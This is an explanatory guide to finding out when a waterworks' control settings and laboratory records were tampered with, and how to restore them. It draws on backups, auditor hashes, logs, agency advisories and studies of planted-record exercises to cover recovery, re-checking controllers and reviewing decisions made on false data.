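Suppose staff discover on 30 June that the low-water alarm, which should sound below 1 metre, is set to 0.2 metres. To find out when the setting changed, they check their own backups and records that other people keep.

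| Evidence | What staff find | When the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 daily backups | All contain 0.2, and the oldest dates from 31 May | By 31 May |
| Weekly hashes held by the county auditor | The hash from 11 May fits a limit of 1.0, and the one from 18 May fits 0.2 | 11 to 18 May |
| Telephone company's records | The alarm called the technician on the night of 14 May | After that call |
| Pump's electricity meter | A long refill on 17 May shows that the tank had been very low, but the alarm made no call | By 17 May |
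| Modem supplier's login records | An unknown login at 02:10 on 16 May | Probably 16 May |

The auditor's hashes are useful even though nobody kept the old settings file. Staff can change the limit back to 1.0 in a copy of the current file, hash that copy and compare the result with the auditor's hash. The hashes will match only if nothing else in the file has changed.

The missing alarm call could have an innocent cause, such as a telephone fault. But the evidence has narrowed the search from six weeks to about three days, so staff can examine the login records much more closely.

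When there are many old copies, staff can find when a record was changed by checking the middle copy, discarding the half that can't contain the change, and repeating with the rest. With 400 daily copies, this takes at most nine comparisons. The search can fail if the attacker temporarily restored the correct value. The attacker may also have altered other records earlier, so staff should repeat the search for each important record.

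File-monitoring software can make it easier to restore records after tampering. NIST's guide to detecting such attacks explains that the software can show what changed, when the changes began and which programs were involved. It needs a baseline, which is a description of the files in their normal state, made before the attack.

If the controller itself sent false depths, no copy contains the true ones. Staff then have to work out when the false readings began from other evidence, such as the pump's electricity use or the technician's monthly visits.

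### When every backup is false

In the example, tampering began 45 days before anyone noticed, and the waterworks keeps backups for 30 days. The oldest backup was made 15 days after the change, so every backup contains the false limit. If staff restored the copy from 29 June, the day before the discovery, they would restore a limit that had been false for 44 days.

A clean backup exists only if

time backups are kept > time from the first alteration to its discovery

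If the waterworks kept the first backup of each month for a year, it would store only 12 more copies and would still have the one from 1 May, but the last clean copy could be up to a month older than the tampering. Backing up every hour wouldn't help if the waterworks still deleted everything after 30 days.

In cases that Google's security company Mandiant investigated in 2025, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days overall and 122 days in both espionage cases and those involving North Korean IT workers (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Intruders using one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days, so victims who kept logs for the usual 90 days could no longer see how the break-in started. These figures cover many kinds of intrusion and don't show how long false data goes unnoticed. Kutscher recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days. Because ransomware groups now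 attack backups directly, he also recommends unchangeable storage and a login system for backups that is separate from the organisation's main one.

### Repairing the records

Suppose the intruder also changed some laboratory results in the waterworks database, but the waterworks had been keeping monthly copies as well as the 30 daily ones. Staff could work in this order:

1. Preserve the evidence. They copy the database, controller programs and logs before correcting anything. Restoring a backup overwrites the false entries, which staff will need later to work out what the official saw. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) also advises protecting the records of the investigation itself, which can include a paper logbook.
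2. Remove the attacker's access. Otherwise the intruder can falsify the restored data too. Staff delete malware, close stolen accounts and fix the flaw that let the intruder in. They also search machines that seem unaffected, since the attack may be continuing there. After a very skilled attack, they may have to replace the hardware.
3. Find the last known good record. Here it is the monthly copy from 1 May, if it passes a check for malware and a sample of its entries matches the laboratory's own reports.
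4. Rebuild later entries from source documents. The laboratory can send its original reports for May and June.
5. Mark what nobody can recover. If one report is missing, the entry should read "unknown", with the reason. An estimate may be useful, but it needs a label that stays with it when somebody copies the figure.
6. Return to service under closer checking. For the first month, the waterworks might compare every new laboratory result with the original report. Staff should decide beforehand what would end this period, such as 30 days without an unexplained difference.

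The fourth step can take a long time. At 20 results a day, there are 1,200 results from the 60 days since 1 May, and re-entering them at five minutes each would take 100 hours. If the logs show that the stolen login changed only nine results, staff could correct those in under an hour. But that would miss any changes the intruder made through a second login. The waterworks could correct the nine immediately and then check the rest against the laboratory's reports, starting with results that still affect a decision.

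NIST's guide *Recovering from Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (McBride, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes the same trade-off for a database in which an insider has renamed an important table. Restoring a backup may lose everything entered since the backup was made, while reversing the change by hand is slower but more precise. Some databases can also undo recorded groups of changes, if the institution set this up before the attack.

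### Checking the controllers

Restoring the database doesn't repair a controller that is running an altered program. In advisory AA26-097A, the FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury tell operators to use the manufacturer's checking tools and to compare the running program by eye with a trusted copy.

The July update adds that operators should check reusable modules, which Rockwell calls Add-On Instructions, because the attackers had changed some of them. An engineer writes such a module once and uses it in many places. If an attacker alters the module that stops a pump at low pressure, the main program can look unchanged because it still refers to the module by the same name. Staff also need to check the settings that connect each sensor to the program. A change may be a legitimate repair, so they should look for a matching work order.

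The trusted copy needs checking too. A copy made in late 2025 predates the first known disruptions but may still not be clean, because the agencies link some servers to the attackers as early as January 2025. The advisory lists these servers' addresses so that operators can search their old logs for them. An operator with 90 days of logs could have searched only about a sixth of the period between January 2025 and the July update.

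Turning a controller's physical switch to "run" blocks remote changes, but it also locks in whatever program the controller holds, including an attacker's version. Staff must therefore check the program before they turn the switch. Later, they should move it out of "run" only for an update and turn it back immediately.

The modems, operator displays and engineers' workstations connected to the controllers also need checking. If the attackers seem to have gained access to one of these devices, the agencies advise wiping it and reinstalling its software.

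### Reviewing decisions made on false data

Reviewing past decisions is probably the easiest step to forget, because by then the records are correct and everything seems to work. McBride and colleagues say an institution should determine the impact of an alteration, but the six cases they work through end with the data or system restored.

Staff can use their list of what each decision depends on to find the decisions that a false figure may have affected. They identify everyone who received the figure between 16 May and 30 June and ask whether the correct figure would have changed what those people did.

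| Decision | Effect of the false data | What to do now | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checked the pipes after the tank ran low on 17 May | No alarm sounded | Test the water and review complaints from that week | Health department, residents in low-pressure areas |
| The official issued no warning on 22 May | The database showed a clean bacteria test, but the laboratory had found bacteria | Retest and look for related illness | Residents, doctors, health department |
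| The council postponed buying a second pump | Seven Monday reports showed no low-water alarms | Reconsider, using the true number of low nights | Council |
| The waterworks sent its May report to the regulator | The report contained altered results | Send a correction | Regulator |

The bacteria result is urgent, so this review shouldn't wait until staff have rebuilt the rest of the database, which could take another month.

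Correcting the waterworks database doesn't correct copies elsewhere. The regulator may have put the May figures into its annual statistics, and a supplier may have trained forecasting software on them. Each recipient needs the affected dates and either the corrected values or a statement that the true values are unknown.

Some decisions based on a false record also need a remedy. If somebody altered a family's income in a welfare database, the office may have refused them a payment. Besides correcting the income, the office has to reopen the case, and may need to waive an appeal deadline that passed while the record was false.

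NIST advises institutions to work out in advance whom they must notify and when, and to check the current law because notification rules change often. They may have to inform customers, partners, regulators and the police separately. In the United States, AA26-097A asks for the date, time and place of an attack, the type of activity, the equipment involved, the number of people affected and a contact person.

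### Exercises with planted records

To decide how long to keep backups, an institution needs to know roughly how long its staff take to notice false data. It can measure this by planting harmless false records. The agencies also recommend continually testing defences against the techniques in their advisory, which include data manipulation.

*Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* (Willing, Dresen and colleagues, 2021) tested 20 intensive care nurses in a simulated German hospital ward. The nurses thought the study was about improving workflows. Actors played three patients, and a professional nurse who knew the plan played a colleague. The researchers made one monitor after another show dangerously low blood pressure, although the patients said they felt well.

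None of the nurses rejected the readings during the first three phases, which lasted about four minutes in total. In the last phase, all six monitors on the ward sounded alarms and the colleague gave hints. Twelve nurses then stopped trusting the monitors. Of the other eight, four stopped acting and four continued with treatment that would have harmed real patients.

The test had only 20 participants, so the share of such nurses who would notice could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The nurses who noticed talked to the patients more and used manual measurements more, but they may have done so because they already had doubts. The test also used alarming values that the patients contradicted. Nurses might take much longer to notice reassuring false values, since no alarm would prompt anyone to check.

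An institution can also plant tests in its ordinary work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a Houston laboratory gave its analysts disguised test cases. A separate quality division invented the names, addresses and offences and packed the evidence like real police submissions. From 2015 to 2018 it submitted 973 cases, and analysts recognised 51 as tests. The division also kept the tests from affecting real investigations, for example by keeping planted DNA profiles out of the national database. The programme measured the accuracy of laboratory work and didn't test whether analysts would notice tampering, but a waterworks could disguise its planted records in a similar way.

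Staff who know about a test will probably look harder than usual, so an announced exercise is likely to make detection seem faster than it normally is. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that analysts may behave differently during open tests than in routine work. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories produced more false positives and more false negatives on disguised test samples than on declared ones.

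*All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) describes a challenge in which organisers secretly added simulated signals to gravitational-wave detectors. Analysts knew about the challenge but not how many signals had been added, or whether any had. A waterworks could similarly announce that it may plant up to five false records during the year.

The organisers of a planted-signal exercise have to keep the details secret until every check is finished. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010), one planted signal fell in a period that the analysts had excluded because of ground vibrations. The organisers revealed the details before the analysts had searched the excluded periods, so the exercise didn't test that later search fairly.

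People can also confuse planted records with real ones. *Open data from the first and second observing runs of Advanced LIGO* (2019) stresses the need to record every simulated signal so that nobody mistakes it for a real event. *Simulating high-time resolution radio-telescope observations* (2022) recounts that after LIGO's first real detection, the team had to make sure nobody had planted the signal maliciously. A waterworks should therefore keep its list of planted records outside its own network and limit who can add to them. It should never plant a value that controls equipment, and somebody who knows the list must be ready to step in before an official acts on a false figure.

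The results of an exercise with planted false records have to include the records that nobody found. If staff find 13 of 20 in an average of six days but miss the other seven for the full 90 days of the exercise, reporting only the six-day average is misleading. More than a third of the false records would have outlasted 90 days of backups. A real attacker may also hide changes better than the organisers did.

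During the exercise, staff should treat every suspicious record as real tampering until the person holding the list confirms that it was planted. Staff must be able to reach that person at night, using a phone number they already have on paper.
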